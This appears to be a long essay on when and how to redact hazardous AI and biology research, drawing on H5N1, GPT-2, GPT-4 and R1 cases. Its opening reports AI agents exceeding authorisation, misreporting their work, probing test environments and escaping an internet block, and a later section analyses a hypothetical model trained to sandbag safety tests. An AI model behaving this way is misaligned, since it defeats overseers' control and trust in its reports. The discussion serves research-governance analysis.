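Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in internal tests, Astra sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and gave users inaccurate accounts of what it had done. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that Astra did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety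 systems, said that Astra was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, but that a more persistent model may also be more likely to go beyond its instructions.

The stated reason is fairly credible because the decision went against OpenAI's commercial interests. OpenAI announced it the day before its annual developer conference, when it would have wanted a new product to show. Safety and commercial motives aren't entirely separate, though, since an agent that misreports its own work is also a poor product. Mint describes OpenAI as working on safety before it releases Astra or later models, so this looks like a delay until a condition is met. The condition is loose. Jain said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation", but outsiders can't tell from that phrase what score would have been good enough.

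### Risks that remain inside the company

OpenAI still had Astra after shelving its release to customers. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. She based this on more than two dozen unnamed sources. An Anthropic spokesperson told her on the record that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of its models. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

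Events that year support Anthropic's point. Unreleased models took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that spent an hour looking for weaknesses in its test environment, then posted its results publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site, despite instructions to use the company's private chat. Anthropic reported in October that its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real web forms and bypassed access limits, with little impact and no effect on customer data.

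In another case, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got past a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. The incident shows that a model can reach outside systems before a review body has a release decision to make.

The objection is therefore strong for models that act and much weaker for papers. Somebody can leak or steal an unpublished manuscript, but the manuscript does nothing by itself. A model that staff use every day can send messages and run code. Refusing to release it prevents misuse by customers and accidents on their computers, but does not reduce the risk to the company itself.

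This is an argument for restricting internal use as well, or for stopping earlier, rather than for release, which would add the risks from customers' use to those from the company's own. Refusal could increase the risk if a company became less careful with a model because the public would never see it. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users, which suggests a lower one for those it keeps. Anthropic said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security, which addresses the risk at a stage when refusing to release the model has no effect.

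A company's unreleased model can still benefit people outside the company. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. A company can publish a proof and keep the model that found it, but this gives the company a good deal of power because it chooses which problems the model works on.

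### Refusals with disputed motives

Refusals to publish are hardest to judge when the institution gives no reason, or gives one that its own staff dispute. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems, including Meta's open-weight model Llama, at a security conference in Virginia. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, in which the researchers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. NIST never published the completed report, and The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays a WIRED investigation into the reasons.

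Several people familiar with the matter said NIST wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected hostility to work on diversity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, which suggests the change of government was not the only cause. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

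Security concerns could have justified withholding the list of 139 working attacks, which is hazardous, but not the whole report. Company representatives attended the exercise, so some of the people who could fix the flaws presumably heard about them. The public lost other findings, such as the participants' complaint that some categories in NIST's risk framework were too vague to use. That criticism would help anyone who tests AI systems, with little benefit to attackers. The administration's July 2025 AI plan then called for this kind of testing and for revisions to the same framework.

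The allegations about OpenAI's economic research involve no comparable hazard. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that the economist Tom Cunningham, who left the company in September 2025, wrote in a farewell message that his team was torn between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm". WIRED's sources said that the company had grown reluctant to publish findings about harms such as job losses, and that at least one other member of the team had left. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research, had complained of publishing constraints when he left in 2024.

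OpenAI denies suppressing research and says it has expanded its economic work. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects but, as the leading actor in AI, had to take responsibility for outcomes. Managers could read this as a call to pair bad news with solutions or as permission to withhold it. Outsiders can't tell which reading they applied without a list of the papers the company stopped.

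OpenAI's chief economist reports to its head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, so the executive responsible for the company's public position is also responsible for research that could embarrass it. Google has moved toward a similar arrangement. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026) reports that it was moving 90 specialists, who assess its models for weapons risks among other things, into the division that handles lobbying. Helen King, who leads them, said the company would continue to support outside publication.

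Outsiders learned of most of these disputes from current and former staff, so contracts that restrict criticism matter. In autumn 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain protested against a clause that barred them for life from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google promised not to enforce the clause against people who leave and dropped the lifetime restriction for new employees, but left existing contracts unchanged. British law already voids such terms where they would block certain disclosures in the public interest, but an employee who is unsure whether a disclosure qualifies may still stay silent.

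The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) suggests a more orderly check, in which publishers keep a public list of the papers they have refused and their reasons. For hazardous work, though, a detailed list would point attackers to the most promising ideas. A review body could instead publish yearly counts by broad category, such as "biological misuse" or "commercial sensitivity", and let an outside auditor check them against the files. Even these counts would have shown whether DeepMind's embargoes were mostly about safety.

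### Where refused work goes

Refusal may also lead authors to release rejected papers some other way, without expert criticism. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute considered whether strict norms would create such a "black market" for research and thought it unlikely on a large scale. Most AI researchers work for universities or companies and need recognised publications for their careers, so they have more reason to choose safer projects than to release rejected papers elsewhere.

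The institute also argued that rejection helps by keeping a paper obscure, whereas a respected journal gives dangerous or shoddy work publicity and an appearance of legitimacy. But rejection does not guarantee obscurity, since the institute itself mentions dubious AI research from preprint servers and weak journals that attracted wide media coverage. The career argument also fails for companies, which don't depend on journals, and for anyone who wants the capability more than the credit.

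Journals face their own version of the unilateralist's curse, since one lenient editor is enough to get a paper published and may not know that others have refused it. The institute suggests that authors disclose earlier submissions and the reasons for rejection. An editor who saw that four others had refused a paper on security grounds could then ask what they had noticed. This would work only among journals that take part.

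## Publishing with the training details redacted

Redaction suits a paper whose findings help defenders but whose method mainly helps attackers. In AI research, most of the method is usually in the training details, so reviewers tend to cut those. But training details include several kinds of information, and a reviewer who deletes them all will remove some that are essential to other readers and that an attacker hardly needs.

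Suppose a safety team trains a language model to hide its ability to help with cyberattacks. The model deliberately fails tests of that ability and helps only when nothing suggests it is being tested. The team finds that standard tests nearly always miss the hidden ability, but one inexpensive check usually reveals it. Anyone who tests models before release needs to know this, but a developer could use the same training method to get a dangerous model past such tests.

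### The training details one by one

Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* describes an early version of the compromise, which was to publish the results and withhold computer code or training data. Withholding the data achieves little if the team generated its training examples with another language model, because an imitator could make a similar set in a few days. It achieves much more if specialists wrote the examples by hand.

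Readers need some details of the training data to interpret the result. If the training examples overlap with the test questions, the model may simply have memorised which questions to fail. Readers also need to know roughly what proportion of the examples taught the behaviour to judge whether a model could learn it by accident. The result would be more worrying if one example in a thousand were enough than if half were needed. The team could withhold the examples and exact proportions but report the number of examples, a rough range for the proportion and the result of a check for overlap.

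The reward design would probably be the most valuable detail to an imitator. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told Axios that one reason to suppress a harmful finding would be if it was difficult to discover but easy to reproduce. A reward can fit that description. The team may have needed months to find one that makes the model fail convincingly without damaging its other abilities, but the reward itself may be only ten lines of code.

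Still, readers have to know what the team rewarded. If the team directly rewarded the model for failing tests, it has shown that a determined developer can build a model that hides its abilities. If it rewarded only ordinary success, and the model began hiding abilities because that helped it succeed, every developer has reason to worry about its own models. The team can say in one sentence which of these happened, without giving the reward formula.

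Redacting the architecture usually does more harm than good. If the team started from a well-known open-weight model, an imitator can start from any similar one, but readers can't judge whether the finding applies to their own models without knowing the original model's type and size. An exception is a new component that makes the behaviour possible, which a reviewer should treat like the reward.

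The training settings include how much the model changes at each step and how long training lasts. They are more useful to an imitator when training runs are expensive. Someone working with a small model can find good settings by trial and error, but that is much harder if each trial costs a million dollars. A reader who wants to repeat the experiment exactly also needs the settings, but one who only wants to know whether the result is fragile can manage with a summary, for example that the behaviour appeared in 17 of 20 runs with different settings.

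Imitators can use the amount of computing power to judge whether they can afford the project, which might encourage some to try it, but they can't learn from it how to do the work. For officials, it may be the most useful number in the paper, because they can use it to judge whether they have to worry about a few large companies or thousands of small groups. An order of magnitude is enough for that purpose, so there is rarely a good reason to leave the number out completely.

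A list of failed attempts saves an imitator from repeating them, and could easily save more time than the settings would. But readers can't interpret the success without knowing how many recipes the team tried and how many worked. If one recipe in 40 worked, few developers are likely to produce such a model by accident, whereas 35 in 40 would suggest that many could. The team can report the count and withhold the list, but it should disclose any failures that reveal a defence. For example, if the behaviour disappeared whenever the team added a certain kind of ordinary safety training, it should tell other developers.

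Redacting two training details can be much more effective than redacting either one alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are ten plausible reward designs and ten plausible data mixtures, that only one combination works, and that each trial costs $500. An imitator who knows the mixture but not the reward design needs at most ten trials, costing $5,000. An imitator who knows neither may have to try all 100 combinations, costing $50,000.

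That assumes the right reward shows no sign of working until the imitator also has the right mixture. If it works a little with any mixture, the imitator can find the reward first and the mixture second, in at most 20 trials and for $10,000. A review body should therefore ask the authors whether they found the pieces one at a time. An honest reader who tries to repeat the work faces the same costs as the imitator, so the review body also needs to arrange another way for outsiders to check the result.

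### What a redaction notice should state

California's Senate Bill 53, discussed above, requires developers to describe and justify what they cut from certain safety documents. A good notice in a research paper would go further and also state who made the decision, who saw the full version and when somebody will review the decision. The hypothetical team might write:

> We removed the training examples and their exact proportions, the reward formula, and our descriptions of 31 failed attempts. This material could help a developer train a model to pass safety tests while keeping a dangerous capability. We removed nothing for commercial reasons. A committee of two employees and three outside experts, none of them authors of this paper, made the decision. Both journal reviewers and a government testing institute read the complete version, and the institute repeated the main experiment. The committee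 will review the decision in twelve months, or sooner if another group publishes a similar method.

Describing the missing material lets readers tell a redaction from careless reporting. The description should name the kind of content removed but not how much each piece matters, because, as Bostrom warned, visible concealment can show an adversary what is valuable. "We removed the reward formula" reveals less than "we removed the reward formula, without which the method fails".

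A paper should also give a separate reason for each cut when the reasons differ. A company may have good commercial grounds for withholding its hardware arrangements and good safety grounds for withholding its reward design, but readers learn very little from a single sentence that gives both grounds for everything. If the paper names the people who decided on the cuts, readers can consider what those people stood to gain.

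Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the people who saw it, so the notice should state what those people did with the full version. A reviewer can find a flaw in the design by reading the methods section, but can't tell whether the experiment works. The institute in the example repeated the experiment, which is much better evidence that it works.

A fixed date keeps the committee from forgetting the matter. The notice also specifies an event, because withholding the material may become pointless long before the year ends.

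A notice can still be false. A research group could guard against this by keeping the unredacted text, as Senate Bill 53 requires of developers, and letting an auditor compare it with the published version.

### A redaction that officials reversed

The best-documented attempt to redact dangerous research concerned bird flu. In autumn 2011 the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent expert committee, to review two manuscripts on the H5N1 virus. Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands had submitted one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin had submitted the other to *Nature*. Both groups had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a substitute for humans.

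H5N1 rarely infected people, but about 60% of known patients had died. That figure may be too high, because it leaves out people who never saw a doctor. A strain that spread easily between people could have caused a pandemic.

*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out that the board had no legal authority over the journals. The US National Institutes of Health published the board's advice in its *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* in December 2011. The board wanted the authors to publish their general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that could let someone repeat the experiments. It also asked them to explain the purpose of the work and the safety measures they had taken.

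The board's members were unanimous. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), they acknowledged that scientists take pride in describing methods carefully enough for others to replicate. They still thought it would be irresponsible to spread these particular methods widely. Fouchier's group disagreed but sent *Science* a revised version, according to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

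But defenders needed some of the redacted details. Public-health laboratories could look for the mutations in wild viruses and get an early warning of a pandemic. The journals therefore agreed to consider redacted papers only if there was a way to share the full details with the researchers and flu-monitoring laboratories that needed them. *Science* wanted a written, transparent plan from the government (Holtcamp, 2012, *One Study, Two Paths*).

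The government never produced a workable way to share the redacted details. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted manuscripts under tight security. They agreed that redaction would not work for these two papers because public-health laboratories needed the information urgently, and they saw no quick way to decide who should receive the details, distribute them to laboratories around the world and keep them confidential. Some participants added that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts (see the next section). American and Dutch export rules were another obstacle, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*.

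In March the board reconsidered revised versions of both manuscripts. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority no longer thought either paper would enable misuse in the near term. One author had explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, not when the animals caught it through the air. New field data also suggested that knowing the mutations would help surveillance, and the majority worried that American secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu.

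The six dissenters thought that Fouchier's paper would still directly enable misuse. They doubted that existing surveillance could soon make use of the mutations, and feared that focusing on them might distract from more important mutations in nature. As director of NIH, Collins accepted the majority's advice in *Statement on the NSABB Review of Revised H5N1 Manuscripts* (2012). CIDRAP News' *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies* reports that both studies appeared in full in May and June.

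The board changed its mind partly because it had come to see the papers as less dangerous and more useful, so this case doesn't show that redaction can't work. But Kenneth Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction had also failed because no agency was willing to pass the details to the people who needed them. The same problem could easily arise in AI. If defenders need the material that a review body wants to cut, the review body should arrange their access before it announces the redaction.

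The board still advised Fouchier to leave out any additional information that would enable someone to build a virus both highly lethal and airborne among mammals.

Later that year, NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) listed four features that could justify changing the content, timing or audience of an H5N1 paper:

- The research creates a virus that could do substantial harm.
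- The harm could come soon.
- Countermeasures are missing or inadequate.
- Misuse would require little further information and only readily available skills and materials.

The board did not decide whether a paper needs all four, but noted that a single one could be decisive. Redaction affects only the last, by leaving more information for an attacker to find. If inadequate countermeasures are the main concern, as they might be for a model that hides its abilities from current tests, it may be better to delay publication until the countermeasures are ready.

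### Two redactions that lasted

A 2022 drug-discovery paper by Fabio Urbina and three co-authors is closer to AI research. Their company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had a program that proposes new molecules and normally penalises any that it predicts to be toxic. A Swiss government institute had invited the company to speak about misuse at a security conference, so the team changed the program to reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the program predicted to be even more toxic.

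The paper explained the hazardous idea, reversing the reward, in a couple of sentences, but the authors withheld details about how they scored the molecules. Their only notice was a bracketed remark that "details of the approach are withheld but were available during the review process". Readers learned that the reviewers had seen the missing details, but not who had decided to remove them or whether anyone would reconsider that decision.

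Several people made the redactions. Ekins recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the authors censored the paper themselves and that the Swiss institute approved it before submission. The editor and reviewers then removed more. Publication took five months, and the journal released the paper by accident, before telling its authors.

These cuts do little harm to defenders, because most of the safety value was in the claim. Officials could understand the problem without running the program, and Ekins lists later contacts with the White House, the FBI and an international workshop on chemical weapons. The benefit to security is less clear. The paper noted that its software resembled open-source tools that were easy to obtain, so a skilled imitator who understood the idea lacked only the scoring details.

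The paper also attracted attention from the *Economist*, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and many others. The authors wrote that they had never thought of this misuse before the invitation, and presumably neither had many people who read about it in the news. Ekins has since asked whether the paper should have been published at all.

OpenAI cut much more from its description of GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model of the standard Transformer type that was trained to predict text, using public and licensed data, and then trained further on human feedback. It gives no further details about the architecture (including the model's size), the hardware, the computing power, how the dataset was built or the training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

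Some of the report's redactions are skilful. One chart shows how accurately OpenAI predicted a measure of GPT-4's final performance from smaller models that used as little as a ten-thousandth of its computing power. OpenAI set GPT-4's computing power to 1 on the chart, so readers can judge the forecast without learning the actual amount. The company also described how it checked for overlap between training data and tests, and it excluded the results of one set of tests after discovering that it had accidentally trained GPT-4 on part of that set. But readers could not verify these checks themselves.

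Researchers objected strongly. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face told Vice that she found it hard to rely on results she couldn't verify or replicate. Ben Schmidt of Nomic, another AI company, wrote that nobody could assess the biases in GPT-4's training data without seeing it. He also suspected a third motive for withholding the data, which was to avoid a lawsuit like the one artists had brought against another company after finding their work in its public training data. William Falcon, who runs Lightning AI, asked how outside researchers could propose solutions when the model went wrong.

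Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision on both grounds. He said that the model had been hard to build and that many companies wanted to do the same. He also expected it to become obvious within a few years that open-sourcing AI was unwise.

Both reasons may have been sincere, but the report doesn't say which applied to which item. A review body can separate them by asking whether it would still withhold an item if every competitor already had it. The answer is probably yes for a reward that teaches a model to hide dangerous abilities, because attackers without a laboratory could still use it, and probably no for the arrangement of the hardware. The same question would help in disputes over what a company may remove from an outside evaluator's report.

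| | H5N1 papers, first advice (2011) | Drug-discovery paper (2022) | GPT-4 report (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material to cut | Methods and specific mutations | Details of how the team scored molecules | Architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction, training method |
| Stated reason | Misuse | None in the notice, though the topic implies misuse | Competition and safety together |
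| Who decided | Government board advised; journals and authors had the choice | Authors, editor and reviewers | OpenAI |
| Access to the full version | A scheme for people with a legitimate need, never completed | Journal reviewers | Planned for unnamed third parties |
| Date for review | None announced | None | None |
| Outcome | Full publication within six months | Details withheld at publication | Details withheld at publication |

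OpenAI planned to give further technical details to third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. This was sensible because it would let outsiders question the redaction. But the report didn't name the third parties or set a deadline, so its readers couldn't check whether OpenAI followed through.

### Recent AI safety papers

The tests of gpt-oss described earlier are closer to the hypothetical paper, because OpenAI's researchers deliberately trained a model to be dangerous. Wallace and colleagues describe that training only at a high level, but they report failed attempts, which help readers judge the effort.

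These omissions matter more than similar ones would in the paper on hidden abilities. The hypothetical team claims that something can happen, and one working model is enough to prove it. Wallace and colleagues, however, claim that gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's o3 even after training designed to make it as capable as possible. Weak training would have produced the same result, so to be convinced, a reader has to know how good the training was, and most of the evidence for that is in the data, rewards and settings.

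The omissions also make the method harder to adopt. Another developer would have to write its own tasks and choose its own rewards. If its model then scored lower than gpt-oss, the developer couldn't easily tell whether the model was safer or the training was worse. OpenAI could reduce this problem without publishing anything more by giving other developers the full procedure under managed access.

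*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, the 2026 study mentioned in the first section, made almost the reverse choice by releasing the recipe and withholding the trained weights. That makes sense for a method that makes agents safer, because other developers need the recipe to use it. It would work badly for the model that hides its abilities, because an imitator could train another copy from the code and configurations, while testers would lose access to the weights, the only thing they could examine directly.

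Apollo Research avoids the hardest cases by limiting which models it trains, so it has no recipe for the most dangerous ones to redact. It says that it does not actively train models for catastrophically dangerous behaviour and never will, and that it runs an experiment only if the benefits clearly outweigh the harms. But some questions are hard to answer without building a dangerous model, such as whether a test can detect one that hides a truly dangerous ability. A group with such a rule would have to test a less dangerous model and hope that the result also applied to more dangerous ones.

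### The conflict with reproducibility

Readers usually trust an experimental result more if other people can repeat it. Safety redactions make that harder on purpose, so they conflict with publication rules that reward reproducibility, such as the Alignment Journal's.

Some rules already allow for restricted access to files. Like the NeurIPS checklist, the author checklist in *To Align or Not To Align* (2026), a machine-learning paper, includes a question about safeguards for hazardous releases. Its guidance lists usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters as examples. According to the guidance, effective safeguards are difficult, but authors should make their best effort in good faith. The paper's authors answered that the question did not apply because they were releasing nothing new except code.

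A checklist could let authors answer "withheld for safety" to any question about methods and attach a notice, so that an editor wouldn't mistake a deliberate cut for an oversight.

Redaction also hinders some kinds of verification more than others. Outsiders can't rerun the hypothetical experiment with the original files if the team has withheld them. They can try to repeat it from the description, but they may get a different result because they chose a different reward. They can still test the main practical conclusion. A testing institute could train its own model to hide an ability, by any method, and see whether the team's inexpensive check finds it. Success on models that several groups built independently is arguably better evidence than an exact repetition, since the check has to work on models whose developers don't share their training methods.

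The team could also publish a complete recipe for a harmless version. For example, it could train a model to hide its ability to play chess and release everything, including the reward formula, so that anyone could repeat the experiment. But if the recipe works just as well for cyberattacks, the team has published what it meant to withhold. If it works only for chess, the harmless version is weaker evidence about the dangerous one. This approach is most useful when the danger comes from the data, such as specialist material that an imitator couldn't easily replace. Here the main hazard is the reward, so the harmless version would probably reveal too much.

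Exceptions for hazardous work could also protect bad science. An author whose result appeared in one run out of 20 might prefer not to show the other 19, and citing safety would look better than not reporting them. Journals can discourage this by requiring reviewers to see the full version, as reviewers of the drug-discovery paper did. They could also refuse to let authors withhold information that gives an imitator almost no help, such as the number of runs.

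Authors can make later checks easier with almost no effort by publishing a cryptographic hash of the complete manuscript. The hash is a short string of characters computed from the file. It doesn't reveal the file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. When the authors release the full version, readers can compute the hash again and confirm that it's the same document. This stops authors from quietly rewriting their methods after another group has failed to repeat the result, though it can't prove that the experiment worked.

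## Whether readers can reconstruct what was cut

Some of the experts who read the bird-flu manuscripts in Geneva thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the redacted parts. Nobody found out whether they were right, because both papers soon appeared in full. AI offers better evidence, because several companies have announced a model while withholding some details of how they made it, and outsiders have tried to rebuild these models and reported the cost.

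These attempts give reviewers some evidence for estimating *r*, the chance of reconstruction in the illustrative model. They also show that an imitator rarely needs the original material. A different reward or dataset that produces the same behaviour is just as useful to an attacker, so a review body should consider how easily someone could replace the cut material, as well as how easily they could guess it.

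### How missing details come back

Announcing a result helps imitators even when the method is withheld. A group that doesn't know whether a goal is reachable may give up after a month of failures. If it knows that somebody else succeeded, it can assume the problem is in its own setup and keep trying.

The rest of a redacted paper helps readers work out what was cut. OpenAI withheld the training data for its language model GPT-2, but a footnote in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained how the company had chosen the web pages. It used pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, and only if the link had earned at least three points from other users. Anyone with a copy of Reddit's posts could apply the same rule. A reviewer could easily leave such a footnote in, because it looks like a reassurance about data quality.

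Related papers supply other missing details. When two students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2, they took their code and most of their settings from Grover, the fake-news model mentioned earlier. Cutting the settings from a paper does very little to stop readers from rebuilding its model if a related paper gives settings that work.

Staff can also carry details out, by leaking them or by changing jobs. An engineer who moves to a competitor will probably remember which approaches failed, even if she takes no documents. Job changes mostly help well-funded laboratories, which can hire such people, whereas a leak to a public website would help everyone. Public replications provide little evidence of how often either happens. The Brown students, for example, replicated GPT-2 without the clarifications they had repeatedly tried to get from its authors.

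People who can use the finished model can train a copy on its answers, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI and David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, suggested that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Neither disclosed specific evidence, according to *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (O'Brien and Chan, 2025).

Experiments have to fill whatever gaps remain. Their cost varies enormously, as the attempts to copy GPT-2 show.

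### The replication of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It published a paper and a much smaller version with 124 million parameters, but withheld the dataset, the training code and the full model's weights. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications.

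Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had trained a copy of the same size by June. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he estimates he spent 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google donated the expensive part, about a week on a large cluster of its AI chips, without asking for formal qualifications. Leahy had to guess several details that OpenAI's paper left out, including how quickly the model should learn at each stage of training and how to join separate web pages into one stream of text.

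His copy was much worse than the original. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) was 109, compared with 8.6 for GPT-2. In *Addendum*, Leahy blamed his training setup and settings, since he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He thought he had found the faults and could easily fix them. He had planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to, but after talking to other researchers he kept it private. He reasoned that even a weak copy could save someone else computing time as a starting point.

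The Brown students did better in August. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the two had no previous experience with language models and used about $50,000 worth of computing, which Google again provided. OpenAI's paper said little about how it had cleaned its data, so they made up their own rules. For example, they discarded documents shorter than 128 tokens (words or pieces of words), while samples that OpenAI released later included documents as short as 40 tokens. Their model still scored about the same as GPT-2 on most datasets. They published the weights and the dataset, partly to show that withholding them was futile.

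By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-size model. The chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large as GPT-2. Hugging Face and Grover's developers had adopted staged releases of their own. In the summer of 2019, then, the redaction was protecting the public less than the restraint of people who had already replaced the missing details. This restraint was fragile because any one group could end it by publishing, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse, and one team did.

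A public copy also helps attackers who could never have rebuilt GPT-2 themselves, because they could download the Brown version. A redaction that stops weak attackers therefore works only until a capable, well-meaning person publishes a replacement. The replacement can also become more popular than anyone intended. Brown University's *AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023) reports close to 500,000 downloads a month of the students' dataset, four years after OpenAI declined to release its own.

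### What OpenAI learned before the full release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps, from the smallest version in February to the full model in November. It gave the larger versions to research partners early, under legal agreements or through a controlled interface. When it released the full model, OpenAI reported these findings:

- People gave the full model's text an average credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version with half as many parameters, which was already public.
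- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.
- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for use on its own.
- OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse.

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues describe how they looked for misuse of GPT-2 by watching websites and anonymous forums with a history of disinformation. People there discussed misusing the model but showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. The team attributed the discussion to press coverage of the announcement, which suggests that the publicity around withholding the model created some of the interest. They acknowledged that they couldn't rule out activity by governments or sophisticated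 criminals, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

The Brown model had been public for more than two months by November, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. Lack of demand, or the difficulty of making the model's output reliable, is therefore a better explanation for the lack of misuse than OpenAI's delayed release. But the observation period was too short, and the monitoring too limited to public forums, to settle the matter. OpenAI itself concluded that obscurity was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could replicate the model whether or not it released the weights.

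Reproducing GPT-2 has since become very cheap. Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672* describes Andrej Karpathy's reproduction five years after the original. In January 2026 he needed about three hours and $73 to beat GPT-2's score across 22 tests, according to a post that Willison (2026) quotes. Karpathy put the cost of training the original at about $43,000, so the cost has fallen by a factor of roughly 2.5 a year.

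| Who | When | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February 2019 | About $43,000 of computing | The original |
| Leahy | June 2019 | €600–800, plus donated computing | Much weaker; kept private |
| Gokaslan and Cohen | August 2019 | About $50,000 of donated computing | Similar scores on most datasets; published |
| Karpathy | 2024 | $672 | Reproduction in 24 hours |
| Karpathy | January 2026 | About $73 | Slightly better test score in 3 hours |

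Better chips explain part of the fall, and so do improvements to training methods that other people published. Nobody had to recover OpenAI's original settings, because better ones had become public.

### The replication of reasoning models

GPT-2 followed a familiar method at a larger scale. OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, is a harder test because OpenAI did not disclose how it had trained the model to work through problems at length before answering. In January 2025, four months after the preview, DeepSeek, a well-equipped company, published a model of comparable ability, R1, together with a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

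DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and outlined how it was trained. In training, the model answers a question several times, a program checks the final answers against simple rules, and the successful answers are made more likely. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek withheld the training data and settings. Other groups therefore had something close to a redacted paper, which named the algorithm and the type of reward but omitted the details needed to make them work.

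A team from the Chinese company ByteDance and two universities published its attempt as *DAPO* in March 2025. The team started from the same open-weight model as one of DeepSeek's experiments, which had scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest. When it followed the outline, it scored only 30%. It then examined the failing runs and made five cumulative changes.

| Change to the training | Score after adding it |
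|---|---|
| None (the published outline) | 30 |
| Ignore answers that the length limit cut off | 36 |
| Let unlikely words gain probability faster | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Give every word equal weight, so that long answers count for more | 42 |
| Skip questions where every attempt is right or every attempt is wrong | 50 |

The second change shows how small a missing detail can be. Training methods of this kind limit how far a word's probability can rise in one step, usually to 20% above its old value. A word with a probability of 1% can then reach only 1.2%, so the model stops trying unusual approaches and its answers become nearly identical. The ByteDance team raised the upper limit to 28% and left the lower limit unchanged. The last change avoids wasted effort, because the method learns by comparing good answers with bad ones and so learns nothing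 from a question whose answers are all good or all bad.

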